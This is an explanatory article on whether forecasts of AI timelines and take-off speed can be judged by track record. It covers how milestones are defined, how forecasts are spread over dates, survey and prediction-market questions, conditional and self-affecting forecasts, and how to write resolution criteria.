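# Can forecasts of AI timelines and take-off speed be checked by track record?

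## What timeline and take-off forecasts claim

Two kinds of AI forecast get most of the attention. A *timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability, such as doing any office job as well as a skilled professional. A forecast of *take-off speed* is a forecast of how long AI will then take to go from one high level of capability to a much higher one. AI researchers, economists, users of prediction websites and a few small groups that specialize in them make these forecasts. Companies and governments act on them years before anyone can know whether they were right. In a RAND Corporation review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) also count the $300 billion or more that a few technology firms put into AI infrastructure each year as an implicit forecast.

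An obvious way to judge a timeline or take-off forecast is to check how earlier forecasts from the same source turned out. A *track record* is the set of a forecaster's or a method's past forecasts that have resolved, together with their scores. A forecast *resolves* when events settle it as true, false or a given number, under rules written in advance. Weather services have many thousands of resolved forecasts. AI forecasters have far fewer, and most of those concern something other than what people want to know.

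### A level and a slope

A timeline forecast gives the year in which the forecaster expects the best AI to reach a certain level of capability. A take-off forecast gives the time the forecaster expects between the best AI reaching one level and reaching a higher one, which shows how fast they expect capability to rise between the two.

Suppose we measure AI capability in points, where 100 matches a good human researcher and 200 far exceeds every human expert. Suppose also that AI is at 60 points at the end of 2026, and three forecasters each draw a curve of its future capability.

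| Forecaster | Points a year, up to 100 | Reaches 100 | Points a year, after 100 | Reaches 200 | Take-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 20 | end of 2028 | 20 | end of 2033 | 5 years |
| Boris | 20 | end of 2028 | 100 | end of 2029 | 1 year |
| Clara | 10 | end of 2030 | 100 | end of 2031 | 1 year |

Anna and Boris forecast the same date for human-level research, but Boris expects a much faster take-off. Clara agrees with Boris about the speed but has the longest timeline to 100. She still expects 200 two years before Anna does.

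People who give the same date for advanced AI often disagree about how fast the world will change afterwards. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Ajeya Cotra assumes that AI able to do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers arrives in mid-2028. She then asks how many years of progress in physical technology, at the old human pace, each calendar year would bring. On a "fast" view, AI that automates AI research improves itself into something vastly superhuman within months. Batteries and spacecraft barely change in the meantime, and then centuries' worth of technology arrives in months or even days. On a "slow" view, the feedback loop starts only once machines also do the physical work behind AI, so progress builds more gradually, though the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that most people who don't worry much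 about AI expect no take-off at all, and think AI will speed up research modestly or merely keep it from stagnating.

Timelines and take-off speed depend on each other. Cotra adds that people who expect a slower take-off probably also have longer timelines to its starting point. An error in the predicted pace of progress also shifts the start and end of take-off by different amounts. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI progress, had AI go from fully automated coding to superintelligence (AI far beyond humans at nearly everything) over the course of 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress was running at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. At a constant 65%, take-off would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, starting less than a year later than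 in the scenario and ending about a year and a half later. These dates are a simple extrapolation, not Lifland and Kokotajlo's forecast, since they expected slower growth in computing power and staff to reduce the pace and AI's own help to increase it. The dates become even more sensitive once growth itself accelerates, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, warns that small changes in the acceleration can move them dramatically.

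### Where people draw the lines

A *milestone* is a described capability or event whose date someone forecasts. Ben Pace's glossary entry on the forum LessWrong counts beating particular benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) as milestones, alongside human-level AI. Mowshowitz lists several things people now mean by "timelines", including when a system with given abilities arrives, when AI takes over AI research, and when human decisions can no longer change the outcome. The most common milestone is *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most mental work, though definitions vary widely.

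Two people who agree about the whole curve will name different years if they draw their lines at different heights. The choice of line also affects the length of take-off. Moving the starting line from 100 points to 80 makes Boris's take-off last two years instead of one, even though his predicted curve is the same. Cotra thinks something like this happens in practice, because people with the very shortest timelines tend to mean a milder form of AGI, which makes their take-off look longer than it is.

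Forecasters also disagree about where take-off starts and ends. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measured from human-level AI to superintelligence. According to Sarma and colleagues, he called minutes to days "fast", months to years "moderate" and decades to centuries "slow". Tom Davidson, writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, starts earlier, with AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends with AI that could automate all of them. He chose this range because he thinks the bigger dispute is about AI that is below human level but already has a huge impact. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, used economic growth instead, and called take-off slow if world output doubles within four years before it first doubles within one. The same take-off could be fast by one of these definitions and slow by another.

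"Human-level" is a particularly unreliable starting point. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A framework for thinking about AI timescales* describes the usual definition as problematic and calls for reference points that would suit many different AI scenarios. The definition is problematic partly because AI's abilities are uneven. A system can write code like an expert but fail at simple physical reasoning, so it isn't clear that AI would reach human level on any single date.

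The words "fast" and "slow" are misleading because powerful AI arrives sooner in a "slow" take-off. Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* that if you plot the two curves together, the slow one is higher at every point. AI capability climbs for years in a gradual take-off, but stays low until some breakthrough in a sudden one. Davidson avoids the problem by forecasting how long take-off will last, which is also much easier to check.

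### A forecast is a spread of dates

A careful timeline is a *probability distribution* rather than a single year. It divides 100% of the probability among the possible dates and "never". The *median* is the year by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the event will have happened. An *interval* is a range of years that contains a stated share of the probability.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a typical timeline forecast. In April and May 2026, the institute asked its panel of AI experts when they expected AGI, defined as a commercially available system that outperforms a strong professional at nearly all non-physical work for at most five times the cost. The experts' median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The middle half of the probability therefore spans 26 years, which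 the median alone does not show.

Those dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave that only an 80% chance. Multiplying by 80% removes the condition and gives chances of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% somewhere between 2050 and 2065. This is a rough calculation because it combines medians from two separate answers.

A survey also contains a second kind of spread, the disagreement between respondents. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed a 2023 survey of AI researchers and found that the median respondent put the automation of all tasks or occupations at 20% likely by 2048 and 80% likely by 2103. But the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048. Unlike one person's wide interval, which expresses doubt, wide disagreement in a group means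 that many members must be far off, whatever happens. Adamczewski urges people not to reduce these results to one median year, and two points on the distribution seem like the minimum to ask for.

A forecast's most likely single year can differ from its median. Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 was their most likely year when they published, and that their medians were somewhat later. These claims are consistent. Suppose a forecast gives 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and 8% to 2030, and spreads the rest thinly over later years. The most likely year is then 2027, but the median is 2030 and there is an 80% chance that 2027 is wrong.

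A probability distribution is hard to refute with a single event, because only a forecast of exactly 0% or 100% can fail outright on one outcome. Any other forecast has to be tested against many outcomes. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Todd reports having given AI a 7% chance of solving, by December 2027, a mathematics problem in the class of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations. Todd calls the estimate "woefully off", which may be right, but events that really have a 7% chance still happen about one time in fourteen. The outcome can, however, change how much a reader trusts one forecaster relative to another. Someone who had said 50% gave the event about seven times the probability Todd did, so a reader who had trusted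 the two equally should now favour the other forecaster by about seven to one. A reader who had trusted Todd twenty times as much should still favour Todd, by about three to one.

### The spread in 2026

Forecasts from 2026 vary widely. The expert panel's forecast of 2050 is among the latest. *Superforecasters*, people whom researchers select for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on politics and economics, gave 2047 on the same question. On Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, the median forecast for AGI was about 2033 early in the year, though Sarma and colleagues note that the site's criteria are easier to meet than many definitions of AGI.

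The earliest forecasts are only a few years out. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, shortened its forecasts in November, mostly because of new evidence that AI was speeding up AI research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. By this they mean roughly that a company would rather keep its automated researchers than have the best human ones. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also revised his forecast in November, and in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) he expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

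Differences in definitions and timing explain part of this gap. An AI that takes over AI research is narrower than one that can do nearly every desk job at a tolerable price, and the panel answered half a year before the November evidence came out. But definitions can't explain all of it. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. That milestone is fairly close to the panel's AGI, yet the panel's answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039.

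Much of the remaining disagreement seems to be about how quickly AI will progress. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median of 2040 for full automation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation Patel (2026) published in late November, Erdil put about 20% on an intelligence explosion before 2029 that yields AI more competent than any human expert, while Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil said they differed mainly over whether AI systems working with a fixed stock of chips could improve AI research enough to sustain a feedback loop through many rounds. If they could, the later milestones would quickly follow the first. The timelines therefore partly reflect a belief about take-off, which comparing the dates alone would not reveal.

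### What a track record puts on trial

A track record can belong to a person, a method, or a theory of how AI progresses, and it is easy to confuse them. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) argues that we shouldn't dismiss the prospect of imminent superintelligence, partly because people with impressive forecasting records take it seriously. That is a fair reason to listen, but the records belong to the forecasters, who may have done well by following the news closely and being careful with probabilities. Neither habit is evidence about whether a feedback loop in AI research will run away.

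A method is a procedure that someone else could repeat, such as extending a trend line, averaging a panel's answers or running a simulation. In principle, its track record is separate from that of the person who uses it. But when forecasters adjust a model until its output looks right to them, a success is mostly evidence of their own good judgement. A theory is a claim about causes, for instance that more computing power will keep producing more capable models. Forecasters usually need extra assumptions to derive a number or a date from it.

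In March 2025 Todd argued that four drivers of AI progress, including larger training runs and more computation at the moment of answering, would all keep working through 2028. So far they have. Todd also made numerical forecasts for the end of 2026, assuming the trend continued. About half were too slow, largely because the forecasts were often a compromise between an older, slower trend and the faster one that began in 2024. The error was in how Todd derived the numbers, so a score based on them alone would wrongly count against the argument about the drivers.

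The larger difficulty is that the most important events happen only once and late, so forecasters can be scored only on smaller, earlier ones. As Sarma and colleagues stress, nobody has a record of predicting AGI, since it hasn't arrived, and good calibration on short, well-specified questions may not carry over. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Some AGI forecasts have resolved because the date they named has passed. But until AGI arrives, these forecasts can only show that some people expected it too soon, not that others expect it too late.

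The forecasts that have resolved are mostly about benchmark scores, company revenues and similar measures. In the same survey as the AGI question, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measuring length by the time a human expert needs. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. Eighteen days later, while the survey was still open, the evaluation organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The experts evidently underestimated the pace of progress on software tasks. The same caution may have made their AGI date of 2050 too late, but the miss is also compatible with their having misjudged only this benchmark and being right about how long AI will take to get from good benchmark scores to competence in every desk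 job.

Take-off forecasts are harder to check. Anna and Boris predict the same curve up to the end of 2028, so even if both forecast every result until then perfectly, their records wouldn't help us choose between a five-year take-off and a one-year take-off. Real forecasters seldom agree so closely, because a theory about what happens after human-level AI usually implies something about what happens before it. For example, on the slow view that Cotra describes, robots and factories should be changing visibly before AI can do all of a scientist's thinking, but the fast view doesn't require this.

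## Which other questions about AI's effects the forecasts depend on

How fast AI improves depends partly on its earlier effects on the world. Investors build data centres because customers pay for AI, AI itself speeds up research, and voters and governments may decide to slow AI development. Forecasts of timelines and take-off speed therefore depend on forecasts of these effects. Someone who changes their mind about AI revenue in 2028 should usually change their forecast of AI capability in 2030 too. This helps with checking, because companies and researchers publish figures for most of these effects every year or quarter, long before anyone can check a forecast of AGI.

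### From revenue to capability

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, use revenue as one of three ways to estimate when a leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. But revenue is an imperfect guide to capability, because revenue growth can slow when AI gets cheaper, even while it keeps getting better. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took in $17 billion from July to September 2026, against $1.4 billion a year earlier. Its revenue grew 47% in that quarter, after 144% in the one before. Price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off its growth between the two quarters.

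*Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX plan up to $828 billion of capital spending in 2026, and that all but Microsoft spent more on it in the third quarter than their operations brought in. They have to cover the difference from savings or with money from lenders and shareholders, whose patience depends on what they expect from AI. The companies also revise their plans within the year. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) added up the 2026 plans of the first four and got at least $640 billion in January and $720–740 billion in October. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion in between and blamed late deliveries of capacity from other companies.

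This money buys chips and electricity, which provide computing power, or *compute*. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by Josh You of the research nonprofit Epoch AI, finds that the compute of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for AI models' output seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it, so supply may be the tighter limit at the moment.

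The International Energy Agency estimated that very large data centres had 36 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* expected 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, which is growth of only about 17% a year. Compute can grow faster than power capacity for a while as chips become more efficient and AI takes up more of each data centre, but anyone who expects compute to keep more than doubling every year should explain where the power will come from.

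AI can help with research without new factories. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to. Lifland and colleagues report that METR guessed AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. If AI speeds up research enough, AI progress could keep accelerating even with a fixed stock of chips. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about this possibility.

Public reaction and law can slow any of these steps. Their effects are harder to quantify, but one possible measure is how long a developer waits before using a new model to build the next one. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a law that sets this wait at 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic is trying out 14 days. A law in one country could matter a great deal, because 72% of the world's AI compute has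 gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

### Forecasts that assume a timeline

Forecasts of AI's effects also depend on forecasts of AI's abilities. A forecast of jobs in 2040 assumes something about what AI will be able to do by then, even if the forecaster never states it. In the late-2025 survey that produced the 92 gigawatt figure, the median expert expected people with up to a year's experience to remain about 7% of new hires at the top 15 technology companies through 2040, compared with 15% in 2019 and 2023.

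The panel's median forecast was that the best AI would score 14% on a hard programming benchmark in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. An OpenAI model scored 33% within weeks of the survey closing. The hiring forecast could still turn out right, and some panellists gave reasons for it unrelated to AI. But to the extent that it depended on the panel's view of AI progress, it is out of date.

Estimates of risk also depend on an unstated assumption about timelines. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow down so that work on preventing harm has time to keep up. On that view, the danger from a given system depends on when it arrives, so someone who expects it in 2040 should be less worried than someone who expects it in 2027.

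So capability and revenue depend on each other. A forecaster can still work through the loop one year at a time, because each step takes time. This year's sales help pay for chips that arrive later, and those chips train models that bring in sales later still. But an error in one year's revenue carries over into the next year's compute, and a small difference at the start can grow into a large one.

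### Conditional forecasts

Many forecasters deal with this by attaching conditions. A *conditional forecast* gives the probability of an event if a condition is met, and it resolves only if that condition is met. The AI Futures Project assumed in its August forecasts that AI companies would go as fast as is technically feasible. In its November forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, it assumed there would be no substantial deliberate slowdown. If governments impose a long pause in early 2027, the November forecast will drop out of the record rather than count as a failure. That is reasonable, but it also makes it easy for a forecaster to excuse a miss, so the forecaster should specify beforehand how much of a slowdown counts as "substantial".

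Readers can easily mistake a conditional forecast for a claim about cause. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of asking whether the economy will be worse if the Democrats win an election. The answer may be yes only because a bad economy makes voters turn against the Republicans. Forecasts about an AI pause have the same problem, since governments are more likely to pause AI when it is advancing fast.

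Suppose AI is equally likely to be on a fast path or a slow one. On the fast path, the chance of AGI by 2030 is 80% without a pause and 60% with one. On the slow path, it is 10% without a pause and 5% with one. A pause lowers the chance on either path. Suppose also that governments would pause AI in half of the fast cases but only one in twenty of the slow ones. A pause is then strong evidence that AI is on the fast path, and the chance of AGI by 2030 is 55% if there is a pause and 34% if there isn't. Both figures are correct, but a minister would be wrong to conclude from them that pausing AI brings AGI closer.

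To address this problem, Alexander suggests including the other causes in the condition, which here means asking about each path separately. The answer is still hard to check because nobody can rerun 2027 without the pause. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore testing AI forecasters on the strategy game *Freeciv*, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

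### Forecasts that change the outcome

When people believe a forecast, they can act in ways that change the outcome. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments at $900.9 billion, nearly all of it for compute, with $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030. That averages more than $100 billion a year, while the company's sales in October were running at $81 billion a year. Anthropic is therefore counting on sales to keep growing, and its spending helps make that forecast come true because the compute goes into better models.

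Other forecasts can prompt actions that stop them from coming true. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI doubling the pace of AI progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a November filing in which the company said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models", rather than on what it had seen current models do. In July the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reports, and in November it cited its own forecast for 2027 as a reason to pause AI development or slow it substantially. If it succeeds, the outcome won't show whether the forecast would otherwise have been right.

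Smaller slowdowns may hardly affect the record. At the end of November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to run it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this slightly underestimates the effect.

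Both descriptions can be right. A six-week delay could decide which company releases the better model next spring. It changes the date of dangerous AI much less, because Anthropic delayed one training run while the rest of its research continued. Waiting periods have a larger effect because they apply to each successive model. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait throughout take-off would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

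If these estimates are roughly right, the training delay would not explain why a forecast missed by a year. But the estimates are only as reliable as the model behind them. In August, even the most aggressive version of that model gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that the group inferred from METR's report in November.

### Finding out why a forecast missed

When a forecast misses by years, it helps to know whether the forecaster misjudged AI or something AI depends on. Suppose that at the end of 2026 Dana predicts that AI will be able to run a small company by the end of 2029. Dana estimates that this will take a training run with 64 times as much compute as the largest so far. Dana also assumes that the compute in the largest run will grow fourfold a year, which would multiply it by 64 in three years. That rate is close to the 4.3-fold annual growth that Our World in Data reports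 for notable models since 2010. But compute only doubles each year, so by the end of 2029 it has grown eightfold, and AI can't run the company.

Dana can now put the real growth rate into the same model. Reaching 64 takes six doublings, so with the right input the model would have given the end of 2032. The wrong input accounts for three years of error. Any gap between the end of 2032 and the date when AI first does the job is due to the model itself.

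| AI first runs the company | Compute by then | Total error | Due to the input | Due to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| end of 2030 | 16 times | 1 year late | 3 years late | 2 years early |
| end of 2032 | 64 times | 3 years late | 3 years late | none |
| end of 2034 | 256 times | 5 years late | 3 years late | 2 years late |

Dana's forecast looks best if AI manages the job in 2030, but only because two large errors nearly cancel. At the end of 2029, Dana can't yet say that the model was right and only the input was wrong, because the model is about what happens at 64 times the compute and the world has only reached eight times. To test the model sooner, Dana would have needed to also predict in 2026 what AI could do at eight times the compute.

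All this works only if Dana wrote down, in 2026, a model exact enough for someone else to rerun and an input with a number, a source and a precise definition. "Compute grows fourfold" could mean several things. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI models grew 4.6-fold while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. A forecaster who hadn't said which one they meant could claim to have been right or blame the input, as it suited them. Even a precise definition may not be enough, because about half of the notable models in the data that Our World in Data uses have no figure for training compute, and many of those are the newest leading models.

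Dana should also give a probability that compute will grow as assumed. Otherwise, Dana could blame every miss on the input, which wouldn't help a reader who had planned around 2029. Dana should also explain why compute would grow fourfold, because the input and the model may fail for related reasons. If compute grew slowly because chip factories fell behind, the model is still untested. But if investors pulled out because AI had disappointed its customers, the model may have been too optimistic about what extra compute would achieve, and the miss would be partly due to that error.

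### Politics as an input

Politics may be the hardest input to forecast. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that the best AI forecasters earned their reputations when the future of AI was mostly a technical matter, and that politics, geopolitics, the economy and culture now shape it more. Nardo's main evidence is Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*. It correctly predicted that chatbots would develop into systems that write notes to themselves and then into agents, and it was about right on the size of the largest training run in 2024. But it also predicted a big surge in AI propaganda and an internet split along ideological lines, and neither happened to the extent Kokotajlo expected. Similarly, *AI 2027* predicted that China would centralise its AI companies by mid-2026, but they are still competing with one another.

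Two scenarios, both involving Kokotajlo, are weak evidence for a general rule, and the contrast is less clear than Nardo suggests. One of the successful predictions was about revenue, which is an economic question, and forecasters in general have also done poorly on technical questions. Alexander notes that this summer top forecasters, human and AI, gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026, and AI solved one in September.

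Still, Nardo is probably right that the usual methods don't work for political and social questions. Forecasters did well by extending straight lines on a graph of AI progress, but no such line shows whether the United States and China will negotiate or how the public will respond to a serious accident. Political decisions could also change a timeline by more than forecasters currently disagree. In August, the three AI Futures Project forecasters' medians for automated coding ranged from November 2027 to January 2030, a gap of about two years, while the international slowdown they want would delay superintelligence by a decade or more.

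## Writing a forecast so that events can decide it

If someone forecasts that human-level AI will exist by 2035, two people could look at the same AI systems on 1 January 2036 and disagree about whether the forecast had come true. The forecaster can prevent this by writing *resolution criteria*, rules that state in advance what will count as the event. Complete criteria specify a capability, a test of it, the conditions under which the AI takes the test, a judge and a deadline.

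### Rewriting a vague claim

Suppose Emil gives "human-level AI by 2035" a 60% chance and wants others to be able to check his forecast. He first has to decide what kind of event he means. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, perhaps only inside the company that built it, from its use in ordinary products and from its measurable effects on the economy. A researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because they are forecasting different things. Emil means AI that any business can buy and that does desk jobs as well as an experienced professional.

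Next, Emil needs a test. He can't test every desk job, so he has a judge draw ten occupations at random after the deadline. If he named the ten now, developers could train their models for them. The AI and a professional then do the same 50 assignments in each occupation, and reviewers compare the results without knowing who did which. The assignments have to be new because old ones may be in a model's training data, a problem that *Long list of AI questions* warns about. Emil also has to define "as well as" with a number. The same list does this for "stalled", suggesting that progress on a benchmark has stalled if the best score improves by less than 2% in four years.

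A system that costs a hundred times a professional's fee, or that needs a person to rescue it every hour, could pass this test without being what Emil had in mind. He therefore limits cost and help. He also has to name a judge and decide what happens if the judge never runs the test. His forecast now reads:

> There is a 60% chance that an AI system on public sale by 31 December 2035 will pass this test. Institute X (or, failing that, Institute Y) picks ten desk occupations at random from the official US list, and gives the system and an experienced professional the same 50 new assignments in each. The system has the same files and software as the professional, gets no human help and costs no more. It passes if, in at least nine occupations, reviewers who don't know who did the work rate the system's work as equal to or better than the professional's at least half the time. If neither institute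 publishes a result by 30 June 2036, the forecast is void.

Anyone could settle this version, but doing so would be expensive. If a professional charges $1,000 for an assignment, the 500 human samples alone would cost $500,000. Forecasters can accept that each of them will be predicting a slightly different thing, or they can put a great deal of work into exact definitions. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, Sempere finds neither option great. Emil's version also no longer covers part of most professionals' jobs, because fifty separate assignments don't show whether AI could look after the same client for five years.

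### How existing questions settle AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) every month, and the panel's median forecast for AGI is 2050. LEAP's AGI question resolves by a vote, so panellists gave the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. To qualify, a commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. It may cost at most five times as much to run as the human labour.

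A vote avoids the need to test hundreds of occupations, and the panel can use common sense about situations that nobody foresaw. The definition also sets the human standard at 2025 performance, so the standard won't rise as professionals get better by using AI. But a panellist who took "every" occupation literally could vote no because AI fell short in just one. A footnote to the institute's summary describes the milestone differently, as outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Panellists could therefore vote differently depending on which description they remembered.

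Votes can also make the answers hard to interpret. In another question, LEAP asked what percentage of panellists would choose each of several scenarios in December 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) objects that the answers don't reveal how likely the respondents think each scenario is. Suppose a panellist gives rapid progress a 51% chance and expects everyone to agree in 2030 on whether it happened. The share choosing "rapid" will then be close to either 100% or 0%, and the panellist could reasonably answer anything from 51% (the average) to 100% (the most likely result). The AGI question avoids this problem because it asks directly for a probability.

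The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the same institute ran in 2022 with 169 forecasters, used a single judge. It asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists by 2030, 2050 or 2100. Bostrom has thought about the concept for decades, and a narrow system trained only to pass a test would be unlikely to fool him. But this means people are partly forecasting one man's opinions. The question also needs a rule for choosing his successor, because he was born in 1973 and it runs to 2100.

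Other questions in and after the tournament described advanced AI differently. Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports these medians for the superforecasters:

| What has to happen | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|
| One AI system passes four specified tests | 50% by 2060 |
| Bostrom affirms AGI | 20.5% by 2050, 74.8% by 2100 |
| Cheap AI can fully substitute for human labour, or has a comparable effect | 13% by 2070 |
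| World output in some year is more than 15% above its previous peak | 3.8% by 2070 |

A straight line between the two Bostrom figures gives about 40% by 2070, three times the figure for AI that can replace human labour. The last two rows come from a follow-up survey that more superforecasters answered, without rewards for accuracy, so the wording may not explain the whole gap. ChatGPT came out during that survey, but this would more likely have made people expect AGI sooner. The follow-up answers were also inconsistent, because the superforecasters gave the same jump in output a lower chance by 2100 (3%) than by 2070.

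Metaculus relies much less on opinion and lists tests instead. Its main AGI question, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (Barnett, 2020), includes tests of conversation, general knowledge, programming and the assembly of a complicated model car. In the conversation test, judges try to tell the AI from human participants who try their best to expose it. An easier question, about "weakly general" AI, includes a shorter conversation test, a set of language puzzles, a school mathematics exam and an old Atari game. In October 2026, Metaculus users' median forecast was November 2030 for the main question and September 2027 for the easier one.

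Anyone can look up whether an AI has passed a published test, but an AI might pass every such test and still be unable to do most jobs. Sarma and colleagues think prediction sites give earlier dates than expert surveys probably in part because a question with checkable criteria has a narrower, easier target. Some forecasters seem to agree. A tiny Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, gives a 76% chance that its creator won't regard the AI that settles the main Metaculus question as AGI.

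Requiring specific tests can also delay the answer to a forecasting question. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick counted three of the four tests for weakly general AI as passed in February, with only the Atari game left. But three different models had passed them, and the question requires one system to pass all four. By July several AI systems had perfect scores in the International Mathematical Olympiad, but the question, which includes a school mathematics exam, was still open in October. A newer model might well pass all four tests, but somebody has to run them and publish the results, and AI companies have little to gain from teaching their best model an Atari game.

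People are also bad at guessing which test will take longest. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that conversation would be the hardest of the four, because it was the only test in which people try to make the AI fail. According to Mollick, AI passed it before the game. And a named test can disappear. The Loebner Prize, a contest for conversational AI, has lapsed, and Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) resolved as "ambiguous".

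A company's announcement is the easiest thing to check. Metaculus' *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?* resolved "no" with little room for argument. But a company may announce AGI to attract investors or keep quiet to avoid regulators, so the answer depends as much on marketing as on what the AI can do.

### Proxies and targets

All these questions use something people can observe (the *proxy*) in place of what they want to know (the *target*). The more exactly a forecaster defines the proxy, the easier it is to meet without reaching the target. A broad description stays closer to the target but leaves more room for argument afterwards. Sempere gives the example of asking what share of work AI has automated. Portable music players gave people a different way to hear music without automating concert halls, and a restaurant owner might similarly change the menu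 to suit machines rather than automate the existing kitchen. A question that listed the old tasks would miss this change, while a general question about "automation" would leave people arguing about whether it counts.

Ajeya Cotra faced the second problem in 2026. In January, she published a list in Planned Obsolescence of tasks that she thought AI had about a 20% chance of being able to do by the end of the year. One was to write, from scratch, a paper that "could get published" in a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. She specified the deadline to the minute. She had in mind a budget similar to what a human would cost, and where a direct test was impractical, she planned to rely on the judgment of friends who understood current AI well.

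By August, AI agents had answered more than a dozen open mathematical questions, with proofs or counterexamples that proof-checking software had verified. Cotra writes in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that she concluded AI had clearly beaten her forecast and said so on X. Several people replied that AI still couldn't explain its results well enough to write the paper by itself. Cotra then called the outcome ambiguous but "beaten in spirit", since she had mostly been thinking about the mathematics. She added that AI writes so poorly that the forecast, taken literally, might still hold at the end of the year.

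"Write a paper" is a poor test because it combines finding a result with explaining it, and in 2026 AI became good at the first well before the second. "Could get published" adds a hypothetical decision by editors who may never see the paper. Requiring actual acceptance would remove the doubt, but peer review in mathematics can take longer than the year Cotra was forecasting. It would have been better to ask separately whether AI would produce a machine-checked answer to an open problem that mathematicians had discussed in print before 2026, and whether three named editors would send an unedited AI manuscript out for review without knowing who wrote it. The first question would have resolved by August, and the second could have stayed open without causing confusion.

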